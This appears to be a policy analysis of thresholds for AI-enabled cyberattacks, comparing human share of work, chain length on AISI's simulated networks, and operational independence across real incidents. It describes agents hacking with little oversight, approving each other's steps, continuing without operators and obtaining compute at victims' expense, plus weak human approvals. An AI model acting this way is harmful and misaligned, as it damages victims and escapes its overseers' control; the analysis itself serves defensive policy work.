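A low human share of the work doesn't necessarily mean that the model is more capable, because operators choose how much to delegate. The same model may do nearly everything for a careless thief and much less for a cautious spy. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) reports a similar problem in older models of fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage. Those models overestimated fan-out because they used one variable for both what a robot could do and how a person chose to divide their attention. In three experiments, fan-out depended on how well the two matched, not on the robots' autonomy alone.

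The operator's skill also changes the share. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, a typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert to about twelve. If prompts and actions count equally, the human share is about 17 percent for novices and 8 percent for experts. The gap was smaller when Anthropic compared similar sessions, but it remained. If hackers behave like programmers, a trigger set at a 10 percent human share would respond to experts working faster (throughput uplift) but could miss novices who are suddenly able to break into systems (capability uplift). Capability uplift may be the more worrying of the two.

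Easier targets also lower the human share of the work. Olsen and Wood had people compete at guiding simulated robots through mazes. When obstacles filled 35 percent of the maze, people using the most capable robots kept about five of them active on average. In a second competition with 22 percent obstacles, people using the same kind of robot and the same controls kept about nine active. A gang that switches from banks to neglected websites might need much less human work per victim, even with the same model.

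Better software for supervising agents can have the same effect. *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested a tool that helps programmers run several coding agents at once. Its 16 participants ran more agents, completed more work and spent less effort tracking the agents, but their control over them did not measurably improve. Some felt they knew the code less well.

The bigger problem for a capability threshold is that nobody can measure the human share of an attack until somebody has carried it out. A developer could instead test how little help a model needs to complete an attack. That would measure the model's ability, but because the tester controls the help, it can't predict how much help criminals will choose to give.

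Even afterwards, the developer sees only part of the work, so it can miss human involvement. In its February 2026 study of agents, Anthropic had Claude judge whether a person was involved in an action. Claude was nearly always right when it found nobody, but it sometimes made the opposite error and reported human involvement where there was none. The records can contain text written by a person even if nobody is steering the agent. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

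### Approval without attention

Someone may also approve an action without considering it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But when the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6 percent rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

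Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most manual approvals with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people are unreliable. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. However, the decline over a session fits decades of research on automation, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. People tend to accept a system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, and they lose track of the situation when they only watch. Over time they may also lose the skills they would need to take over. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that oversight of individual actions is "already showing strain" for this reason.

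In an attack, the problem should get worse as one person takes on more victims. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation", where the agents produce more than people can properly review and the failure can go unnoticed for a long time. If the criminal with 25 intrusions took on 250, each review would have to shrink from ten minutes to about one. A person would still give every approval but might have very little influence on what the agents did.

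The approvals in the 2025 campaign may have been more meaningful than those in Anthropic's experiment. There were only a few per target, and they concerned whether to break in or what to steal. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes but only 3 percent of its permission requests, which suggests people pay more attention when deciding what to do next. The spies also had good reason to check Claude's work, because it sometimes invented findings.

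An approval might not come from a person. An operator could have a program reply "continue" after a suitable delay, and the developer's records might look the same as if a person had replied. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent's "GO" was enough for another to proceed. So a law that depends on "meaningful" human oversight, as California's does, can't be applied by counting approvals. Better evidence would be how often the operator rejected or changed a proposal, and whether the operator had time to read it.

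This is also a reason not to require a person to approve every action as a safeguard. Anthropic argued in February that such rules would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents and so benefits from fewer interruptions, but its later experiment supports the argument.

### Using the measure in incident reports

The human share is much more useful for describing an attack than for deciding in advance whether a model is dangerous. An incident report shouldn't reduce it to one percentage, though. It would be better to state separately:

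- how long people spent on preparation, and how long on the attack itself
- how many victims each operator handled at once
- who made each important decision, and how often a person rejected or changed the AI's proposal
- which of these figures are estimates, and what the investigators couldn't see

Readers could then calculate whichever share they needed. Much of the argument over Anthropic's "80 to 90 percent" was about what the figure included, and a report in this form would have settled that part. If companies used the same counts every year, readers could also see whether individual attackers were handling more victims, which is what defenders most need to know to plan their staffing.

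A developer can use the same information to decide which accounts to investigate. An account that targets dozens of unrelated organisations with hardly any human input is worth investigating, though an authorised security firm might produce the same pattern.

If investigators establish that a model completed a serious attack with very little human help, its developer should treat that as proof that the model has at least that much ability, and review its safeguards. But a high human share shouldn't reassure the developer. In the Mexico attack, the human share would have been above a 10 percent limit if prompts and commands counted equally, yet the attacker took hundreds of millions of records from nine agencies, and investigators reported no human accomplices.

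## The length of the task chain as a trigger

Developers can measure chain length before they release a model, which they can't do with the human share of an attack. They either count the steps the model completes in a simulated network or estimate how long a skilled person would need for the tasks it can do.

### Steps completed in simulated networks

AISI's 32-step test, The Last Ones, uses a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with initial access and has to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, or nearly 40 minutes per step.

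AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With the 20-step limit from the invented example of the two gangs, only Mythos Preview would set off the trigger. But an average doesn't show how far the best attempts got, and a criminal may need only one good run, so the rule would also have to specify which figure counts.

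AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, the simulated attack on an industrial control system. Some of the improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, since a model with a true success rate of 50 percent would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about 17 percent of the time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's later post reports 3 of 10.

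AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra is the model that OpenAI declared Critical in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra is its November successor. The times and costs in the table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

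| Simulated network | Model | Complete runs | Computing budget or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens per run |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens per run |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens per run |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens per run |
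| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not stated |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | Median $429 and 42.6 hours |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Median $168 and 15.4 hours |

(Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.)

GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that the number of steps in a task is a poor measure of how difficult the target is. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that Sol came close to completing The Last Ones in July. Sol never solved Zero Energy, though AISI notes that it might have with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

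Zero Energy also shows a problem with counting steps at all. Unless the designers plant a route, the number of steps depends on the route the model finds. A model that is better at hacking may find a shorter route, and it would then count as less dangerous under a trigger based on the number of steps.

AISI considers the result evidence that both Astra models meet OpenAI's whole-attack condition for Critical. OpenAI had published much less about that condition in September. AISI's evidence has gaps, though. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team responding to alarms, and that a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. Still, AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a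 ceiling" for what the models can do.

### Task length in human working time

The second measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. AISI assigns each task in a collection of self-contained hacking tasks the time an expert would need. It timed people on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI then uses a model's success rates to calculate the task length at which the model would succeed 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, that length was 16 minutes.

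In February 2026, AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did so well that the test could hardly measure them. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

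Other researchers use a lower reliability standard of 50 percent. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten professional security experts and found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks of roughly three hours on a budget of two million tokens. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the firm's estimate of a 5.7-month doubling time since 2024.

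Comparing horizons from different studies is risky. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes a June 2025 study that put the best models' horizon at six minutes, also at 50 percent. The two models in the Lyptus study came out eight months later and had a horizon about 30 times as long. At one doubling every 5.7 months, the horizon should have grown to only about 16 minutes in that time. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks and how the researchers ran the models. In Peters's study, for instance, each model got only one try.

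The computing budget alone can decide whether a model trips a trigger. METR's example tier, which asks for 50 percent success on challenges that take an expert eight hours, is the clearest chain-length threshold anyone has written for hacking. A summary of the Lyptus study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, puts GPT-5.3 Codex at 3.1 hours on the two-million-token budget. When the researchers reran its failures with ten million tokens, the horizon rose to 10.5 hours. The same model would therefore fall well short of METR's tier on the small budget and pass it on the larger one. (Rerunning only the failures also gave the model a second chance at them, so the extra tokens may not explain the whole increase.)

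A long task can also be a single step in an intrusion. For example, an expert might spend ten hours working out how one program functions without its source code. Mythos Preview always solved AISI's longest self-contained tasks, yet even its newer version failed to finish The Last Ones in 4 of 10 attempts. A time horizon measures how hard a problem the model can solve, but a real attack also requires the model to connect the solutions.

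### Why recovery matters more than length

If every step succeeds with probability *p* and a single failure ends the attack, a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A chain of twenty steps, each with a 95 percent chance of success, succeeds about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). Raising each step's chance to 99 percent raises the chain's to about 82 percent.

Suppose the agent can retry each failed step once. It then fails a step only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of the time. The whole chain succeeds 0.9975²⁰ = 95 percent of the time. A fairly unreliable agent that can recover from an error therefore does better than a much more reliable one that can't.

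| Success at each step | Retries | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | None | 82% | 37% |
| 95% | One | 95% | 78% |
| 95% | One, but only after half of the failures | 59% | 7% |

An agent with a 95 percent chance of completing each step is more likely to finish 100 steps with one retry per step than 20 steps with no retries. A score for chain length therefore depends heavily on how well the model recovers from failed steps, and two models with equal technical skill could get very different scores.

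In the last row, half of the failures end the attack. The agent may not notice that it has failed, as when Claude reported passwords that didn't work in the 2025 espionage campaign, or it may keep making the same mistake, or the failure may set off an alarm that leads a defender to shut the intruder out. The arithmetic is the same in each case, so results from undefended networks call for caution. In The Last Ones, AISI didn't penalize actions that would set off an alarm, so the models it tested could retry more freely than a real intruder.

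These calculations assume that all steps are equally hard and that failures are independent, and neither is quite true. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. If the steps were equally hard, that would imply a success rate of about 96.3 percent per step, and the failed attempts would end after about 12 steps on average. But the model averaged 22 steps over all ten attempts, so its seven failures must have averaged about 18. Ten attempts aren't many, but this suggests that the model failed at a few hard steps rather than at a steady rate throughout the chain.

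AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. On average it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that such a stall doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill for that step or the ability to keep planning over a long task. The distinction matters to a developer because an attacker could make up for a missing skill with one specialised tool in the scaffold, while poor planning would affect every long attack.

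Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on separate network-attack tasks rose from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The rate rose from 85 to 100 percent on finding and exploiting flaws, and from 27 to 59 percent on long scenarios that also required planning and recovery. Small gains at each step can multiply into a large gain over a chain, but Astra's perfect scores in network attack and exploitation would suggest a rate much higher than 59 percent on the long scenarios. Its evasion score was barely higher than Sol's, which may explain some of the shortfall, and weaknesses in planning or recovery probably explain some of the rest.

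More computing power may help mainly by letting models recover from failed attempts. AISI found that recent models gain disproportionately from larger token budgets. The extra tokens let a model try something else after a failure, which helps only if it learns from its mistakes instead of repeating them.

### What a human check adds

A person can help a model recover from errors it can't fix alone. Suppose someone checks the agent's work after every fifth step of a 20-step attack, always spots a failure, and lets the agent redo those five steps once. Each group of five succeeds 0.95⁵ = 77 percent of the time on the first try and about 95 percent of the time within two tries. The whole attack's success rate rises from 36 percent to 81 percent.

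A chain-length trigger can therefore miss what a model can do with a little human help. A developer whose limit is 50 percent success over 20 steps would conclude that this model falls below it, because the model succeeds only 36 percent of the time on its own. But a criminal using the same model would usually succeed by spending a few minutes on four checks. The operators in the 2025 campaign may have gained a similar advantage by reviewing Claude's findings.

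A human check adds much less once the model can recover from failures by itself. An agent that retries each failed step once succeeds 95 percent of the time, so a person who only looks for failures could add at most five percentage points. Attackers would then have little reason to keep checking, except for decisions they want to make themselves. When the agent mistakes a failed step for a success, a person may still catch the error, which is more useful than another retry.

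### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

If longer or more varied attacks were more dangerous, this should show in the records of actual attackers. Guru and colleagues tested a related idea by counting the different techniques used by each of the 832 banned accounts in their sample.

They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up three elements: the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. Multiplying the elements would have given a score of zero whenever one was missing, so someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would have appeared harmless. The score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

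The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (r = 0.27), accounting for about 7 percent of the variation. GTG-1002, the operator of the 2025 espionage campaign, received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, even though the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose sharply.

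The true correlation may be somewhat stronger than 0.27. The sample included only users Anthropic had already banned for malicious activity, and leaving out harmless users tends to weaken a correlation. Mistakes in extracting techniques from written summaries would also weaken it. Still, a simple count of techniques looks like a poor trigger.

The number of techniques an attacker uses doesn't show how long the task chain is. An attacker who asks for 30 unrelated pieces of code uses many techniques without any chain, while an agent that breaks into 50 machines in succession may use the same few techniques throughout.

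Guru and colleagues conclude that the most dangerous attackers are distinguished by orchestration, meaning that they build a scaffold that lets the AI connect the stages of an attack and decide what to do next. Orchestration plausibly explains how GTG-1002 could attack so many organisations, but the study provides only limited support for the claim that it distinguishes the most dangerous attackers in general.

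The researchers did not measure orchestration across the 832 accounts, so there is no figure to compare with 0.27. They showed that breadth and technical skill were weak predictors, then pointed to one extreme case in which orchestration was conspicuous. But the group in that case was also state-sponsored and broke into government systems, which would presumably raise its threat profile and impact score however it organised the work.

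The design of Anthropic's score adds to the difficulty because the model's contribution is one of its three elements. An attacker who lets Claude run an operation should therefore score higher almost by definition. The researchers checked technical skill for this kind of circularity. When they removed skill from the score, the six highest-risk accounts stayed in the same order, and the correlation between skill and the rest of the score was 0.28. They describe no similar check for the model's contribution.

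The sample could also overrepresent orchestration, because the researchers left out accounts with too little detail to classify. An agent running a whole intrusion leaves a much more detailed record than a skilled attacker who asks Claude for one crucial exploit and does everything else by hand.

The best support in the data comes from lateral movement. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, and no other technique was as strong a marker of a high score. This suggests that letting the AI act inside a victim's network matters more than the number of techniques. However, the difference is about ten points on a 100-point scale, and the same scoring problem applies. The 80 percent of attackers who had used Claude Code, a tool designed for agents, had a risk statistically indistinguishable from that of the others.

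Orchestration may make an attacker more dangerous, but serious attacks don't require it. People directed every step of some of the most serious compromises in Anthropic's September 2026 report.

### What the tester has to decide

The length of the task chain can be tested before a model is released, which is a strong advantage, but the result depends on the test conditions. AISI limits its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold so that it can compare models over time. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

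By contrast, a developer that wants to know whether a model is dangerous needs to test it with the best scaffold available and a budget that a serious attacker could afford. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy at a median cost of $168, which would deter very few criminals. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation understates the risk, and that evaluators should test the whole system of model, scaffold, tools and autonomy. Booz Allen is a consultancy that urges heavier spending on AI-driven defence, but AISI's results support it on this point.

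Developers may also run out of tests that are long enough. AISI spent five months building and securing Zero Energy, and the Astra models solved it on its first use. Thesis9 reports that AISI can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier networks. A company that set a limit of 100 expert hours would struggle to find enough tasks of that length, or enough experts to time on them.

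Even a very long test may not measure whether an agent can keep its access to a network for months. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites Mandiant's finding that intruders in 2025 spent a median of 14 days in a victim's systems before anyone detected them. A thief with an agent as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra would usually need much less time than that. But a spy might want to stay for months, and completing a network takeover in 15 hours doesn't show that an agent could remain that long.

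### Short chains repeated at scale

Many attackers don't need a long chain. Suppose a model succeeds at each step 70 percent of the time and never recovers from a failure. It would complete a 32-step attack about once in 90,000 attempts, so it would look harmless in a test like The Last Ones. But it would complete an eight-step robbery of an online shop, like the one in the invented example, nearly 6 percent of the time, so a criminal who used it against 10,000 shops would rob about 576 of them.

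Low prices make this worse. A run of 100 million tokens in AISI's networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another model that anyone can download. If an agent succeeded once in 50 attempts at $1.19 each, a criminal would pay about $60 per victim. The exploit_agent system that Google found also automatically repeated a short sequence of studying a fix, writing an exploit and running it.

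Attackers can also divide a long chain among themselves. One group often breaks in and passes the access to another, which then steals data or demands a ransom. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Ransomware attackers got in through an earlier compromise in 30 percent of operations, double the share in 2024. Two gangs, each using a model that can complete ten steps, might therefore carry out a 20-step attack without either model exceeding a limit of 15 steps.

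AI agents can divide the work of an attack even if their operators haven't arranged it. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model build on the progress another model had already made in a target system, which saved time and money. A developer that tests its model only on untouched networks would miss this.

A lower limit would cover more of these attacks but would barely distinguish between models. An eight-step limit would cover the robbery of the online shop, but also Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps in The Last Ones, and GLM-5.2, which usually reached at least step 11 and which its developer can no longer withdraw.

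## Operational independence as a trigger

A trigger based on operational independence would apply when an AI can carry out an attack, from general goal to result, without any human decisions. OpenAI's whole-attack condition and California's definition of a catastrophic cyberattack both come close to this. The test doesn't require counting hours or steps, but an attack involves several kinds of decision, and an AI may make some alone and leave others to a person.

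### Five parts of independence

At least five parts can be judged separately:

- **Choosing targets.** The AI picks the victims itself, given only a general goal such as making money.
- **Authorising escalation.** The AI decides to take a more serious step, such as breaking in or copying data.
- **Recovering from failure.** The AI notices that something has gone wrong and finds another way.
- **Obtaining money and computing.** The AI gets the funds, accounts and machines that the attack needs.
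- **Continuing after the operator leaves.** The attack carries on if the person who started it loses interest or goes to prison.

Choosing targets and escalating without approval depend mostly on permission. A model that can break into a website can usually pick one from a list, and an operator can let it escalate alone just by leaving out the approval step. Recovery depends much more on ability. Whether an attack outlasts its operator depends partly on where the model runs, since a mediocre agent on a forgotten server may keep running longer than a highly capable one on an account the developer can close.

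Attacks that continue without their operators are also much older than AI agents. The Morris worm spread across the early internet in 1988 with no further instructions from its author. But as Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out, a conventional worm does the same thing on every machine, so a single patch can stop all its copies. An agent that can both run without an operator and recover from failure might switch to another method after the patch, so the two abilities are more dangerous together than separately.

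### How the cases compare

In the table, "AI" means the AI handled a part of the attack with no known human decision, "person" means people handled it, and "shared" covers everything in between. "Not public" means the published accounts don't establish who handled it.

| Case | Choosing targets | Authorising escalation | Recovering from failure | Money and computing | Continuing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
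| 2025 espionage campaign | Person | Shared | Shared | Not public | Person |
| 2025 extortion | Shared | Shared | Not public | Shared | Person |
| Russian espionage | Person | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| ShinyHunters data thefts | Person | Shared | Shared | Person | Shared |
| Chinese-speaking spies (GTG-10007) | Not public | Shared | Not public | Not public | Shared |
| Attacks on AI companies (GTG-50020) | Person | AI | Not public | Person | Shared |
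| Hacktivist (GTG-50029) | Person | Not public | Not public | Not public | Shared |
| Six-hour credential theft | Not public | Not public | AI | Person | Shared |
| exploit_agent | Not public | AI, up to the break-in | Not public | Person | Shared |
| PaperCut campaign | Shared | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Internet provider | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
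| Hugging Face (OpenAI's test) | AI | AI | AI | Testers | AI |
| Open-source project (UK test) | AI | AI | AI | Testers | AI |

Some of these ratings are debatable. The 2025 spies approved the most important steps, so "shared" may overstate Claude's role in escalation. "Shared" in the last column covers anything from a scheduled job that copied files to agents that worked for days with little supervision.

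No AI handled all five parts. The two tests came closest, but nobody had ordered those attacks, and the testers supplied the computing. In the attacks by spies, criminals and the hacktivist, no AI is known to have chosen the victims entirely on its own. Attackers usually want something from a particular kind of victim, so this probably has little to do with the AIs' ability.

The evidence of independence is weakest for obtaining money and computing power. The Russian group's agents set up servers for phishing, and Claude helped the 2025 extortionist decide how much to demand, but people seem to have kept control of the money. SecurityBrief describes an intruder who entered a victim's cloud with an exposed access token, switched on AI services there, started new machines and requested more graphics processors. An agent that did all this on its own initiative could keep itself running at the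 victim's expense.

Recovery is probably improving fastest. Vanderlee, the Google analyst, told Information Age that agents now "autonomously explore multiple attack paths" and troubleshoot errors. She was describing attackers' agents in general, so her remark doesn't fill the gap in the exploit_agent row.

Of the 55 ratings for the 11 attacks outside testing, 22 are "not public". The internet provider's row is completely blank, although Microsoft saw a fast intruder who adapted to almost every failure. An investigator would often be unable to apply this trigger to a real attack.

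### Published scales of autonomy

Several researchers have proposed scales that could replace a yes-or-no test. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts the levels used for self-driving cars. Its scale runs from Level 0 (no tools) to Level 5 (full autonomy) and covers planning, scanning, exploiting and mitigating. The paper describes CAI, an open-source security framework that is designed to reach Level 4 with a human overseeing the AI's choices.

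*CAI Fluency* (2025) describes Level 3 as an AI running complex security work within defined limits and Level 4 as an AI making tactical decisions with significant independence. It calls Level 5 "theoretical". By these descriptions, the 2025 espionage campaign, which Anthropic discovered a month after the paper came out, was roughly Level 4. exploit_agent arguably reached Level 5, but only for the break-in. None of the scale's four activities covers money or computing, or whether an attack would continue without its operator.

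*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the user's role. From the least autonomous agent to the most, the user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. The 2025 spies were mostly approvers. The Russian group would need at least two levels, because it was close to an observer in its phishing and much nearer to an operator in its intrusions.

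On this scale the user can be another AI, so the agents that authorised one another's steps in the attack on Hugging Face would count as approvers. An investigator using the scale to judge human oversight would have to check whether the approver was a person.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from an agent's capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly gives an agent one level for what it can do and another for what its organisation allows. The capability level informs the permission level but doesn't determine it. This is sensible for a company that deploys its own agents, but a criminal will allow an agent to do whatever is useful. A developer setting a threshold therefore has to assume that attackers will grant full permission, and focus on capability.

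The scales are hard to apply. *Defining AI Agents* notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so a developer could end up measuring something like chain length, as in METR's example tier. One scale in that survey defines full autonomy as performing "all tasks without oversight or control", which combines independence with breadth, so an agent that only broke into websites could be completely unsupervised and still not count as fully autonomous.

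*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) instead rates agents by inspecting their code, much as Google did with exploit_agent. This is much safer than running an agent against a target, but it only shows what the scaffold permits and can't establish whether the model would succeed in an attack.

### Why Mittelsteadt and colleagues put detection first

In their May 2026 report on attacks by autonomous agents, Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe operational autonomy as a shift from tools that execute instructions to systems that "reason and make decisions independently". Claude met this loose definition in 2025 for many technical decisions. Some of the same researchers have also described a much stricter standard, which requires an AI to keep up attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or longer without supervision, and to match a criminal group of about ten experienced hackers. No case in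 the table meets that standard.

They think the main gap is in knowledge of what attackers' agents are already doing. Defenders know little about how these agents behave or what traces they leave, and often can't tell whether an agent has stayed within its authorised limits, which models it uses, whether an incident belongs to a larger campaign, or whose authority the agent is acting on. Policymakers have "almost no empirical basis" for judging how much autonomous attacks matter.

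The researchers consider four kinds of defence: delaying the spread of dangerous models, strengthening targets, detecting attacks and disrupting them. They prioritise detection because much of the rest depends on it. For example, defenders must find an attacker's servers before they can shut them down. The researchers also cite modelling in which a modest improvement in detection greatly reduces an attacker's chances of success.

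An invented example shows why. Suppose an agent has to get through five layers of defence, each attempt on a layer succeeds 20 percent of the time, and the agent retries until it succeeds or the defenders catch it. If each failure has a 5 percent chance of getting it caught, the agent's chance of passing one layer is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 83 percent, and its chance of passing all five is about 40 percent. If each failure has a 10 percent chance of getting it caught, the chance of passing all five falls to about 19 percent, and at 20 percent it falls to about 5 percent. Without any detection, the agent would eventually get through every time.

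Detection thus limits the value of recovery, the ability that contributes most to long attacks. But the researchers also expect agents to vary their code and behaviour so much that current detection methods often miss them, and to divide the work among several companies' models. They cite a study in which two models working on malicious code succeeded 43 percent of the time together and 3 percent of the time in isolation.

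Their proposals include decoy systems that attract agents, persistent digital identities that help defenders recognise legitimate agents, and an exchange where companies pool warnings. A decoy could be especially useful for judging independence because its owner can create obstacles and watch how an intruder responds, although the owner still couldn't tell from this whether a person had approved the response. The researchers acknowledge that most agents running on attackers' own models wouldn't have the digital identities.

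IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* predicts that autonomous attacks will exploit existing gaps in defences more than they will make current controls useless. If so, ordinary security work would prevent many of them, whether or not anyone could tell that an agent was responsible. Applying an independence trigger to real attacks requires detecting the agent's role, but that isn't obviously the best use of a small hospital's security budget.

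### Scarce people and absent operators

One argument for the trigger is that a fully independent AI removes the need for scarce experts. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* concludes from the 2025 campaign that a general-purpose model with ordinary security tools can do much of an advanced intrusion team's work. Costello, the Queensland computer scientist, told Information Age that AI lowers the cost of work that small criminal groups might once have needed a specialist to do. He thought well-resourced states still had an advantage in long, targeted operations.

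If an attack needs no human decisions, the attacker's budget becomes the main limit. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's Zero Energy network, $100,000 would pay for almost 600 attempts.

However, the difference between a little human involvement and none is smaller than this suggests. A criminal who spends ten seconds on a decision after every four hours of an agent's work could in theory supervise 1,441 attacks at once, and few criminals would need more. The shortage of skilled people therefore eases gradually as agents improve, and most of that easing may happen before attacks stop needing human decisions.

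The better argument for this trigger is that an attack is harder to stop when the AI can continue without its operator. When an attack needs a person's approval to proceed, arresting that person or closing the account will usually halt it. If the AI does not need the operator, defenders have to find and shut down every machine it runs on, or remove its access to every victim. The last human decision matters a great deal here because it is the last point at which pressure on a person can end the attack.

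Even then, a company might be able to switch off the model that the attack depends on. Police had no criminal to arrest for the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents responsible ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could stop them once it noticed. An agent running an open model on machines it had obtained for itself would be much harder to stop. The trigger is therefore most useful when it covers the last two parts together.

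### Harm, testing and delay

An all-or-nothing trigger would not have applied to any case in the table, because no AI is known to have obtained its own money and computing. In those cases, attackers stole government records, extorted hospitals and emergency services, and took data from hundreds of companies. The strongest evidence against waiting for full independence is Anthropic's finding that people directed every step of some of the most serious compromises. A developer could face years of serious misuse before this trigger required it to act.

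Full independence is also hard to test safely. IAPS calls for evaluations that use attackers' scaffolds in real-world scenarios, but the July 2026 incidents showed what can happen when a capable agent can reach the real internet during a test. To test how a model chooses targets, an evaluator has to offer it many plausible ones. To test whether it can raise money, someone has to provide money it could steal.

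An evaluator could build a closed imitation of the internet with a few hundred invented companies, a payment system and computers for rent, then cut off the operator's access halfway through an attack and see whether the attack continued. This would be expensive, and a model that recognised the imitation might behave differently than it would in a real attack. But it would test parts of independence that the published tests on simulated networks leave out.

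The ability may also exist long before anyone uses it. Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated takeover of a corporate network in April 2026. According to Riley, Google reported in September that it had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines deployed against real targets, and two months later it reported exploit_agent. Someone may have used such a system earlier without Google finding it.

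Early warning is an advantage in a capability threshold because the developer needs time to prepare. But nobody knows how long it will be before attackers use a model's ability to operate independently. If a company restricts the model years before then, it also keeps the model from defenders for those years. Waiting for a real case means the company may first learn of the ability when a victim reports an attack.

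### A graded trigger

A developer could respond to each part separately instead of waiting for all five. In the version below, a part trips the trigger when the AI handles it alone. A "shared" rating leads to a warning, after which the developer must investigate and test for that ability. The responses are illustrative, and no company has adopted this scheme.

| Part | Response when tripped | Cases that trip it | Cases that lead to a warning |
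|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Block open-ended searches for victims and investigate accounts that attack unrelated organisations | Both tests | 2025 extortion, PaperCut |
| Authorising escalation | Require approval that the agent can't give itself before it acts on outside systems | GTG-50020, exploit_agent, both tests | 2025 espionage, 2025 extortion, Russian espionage, ShinyHunters, GTG-10007 |
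| Recovering from failure | Limit advanced hacking functions to vetted users | Six-hour theft, both tests | 2025 espionage, Russian espionage, ShinyHunters |
| Money and computing | Add identity checks and spending limits, and alert cloud providers | None | 2025 extortion, Russian espionage |
| Continuing alone | Monitor agents in real time and prove that shutdown works | Both tests | Russian espionage, ShinyHunters, GTG-10007, GTG-50020, GTG-50029, six-hour theft, exploit_agent |

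Twelve of the 13 cases would have led to at least a warning. The exception is the attack on the internet provider, about which too little is known. Anthropic would have had a reason to investigate escalation and recovery as soon as it understood the 2025 espionage campaign, even though people had chosen the targets and approved the break-ins.

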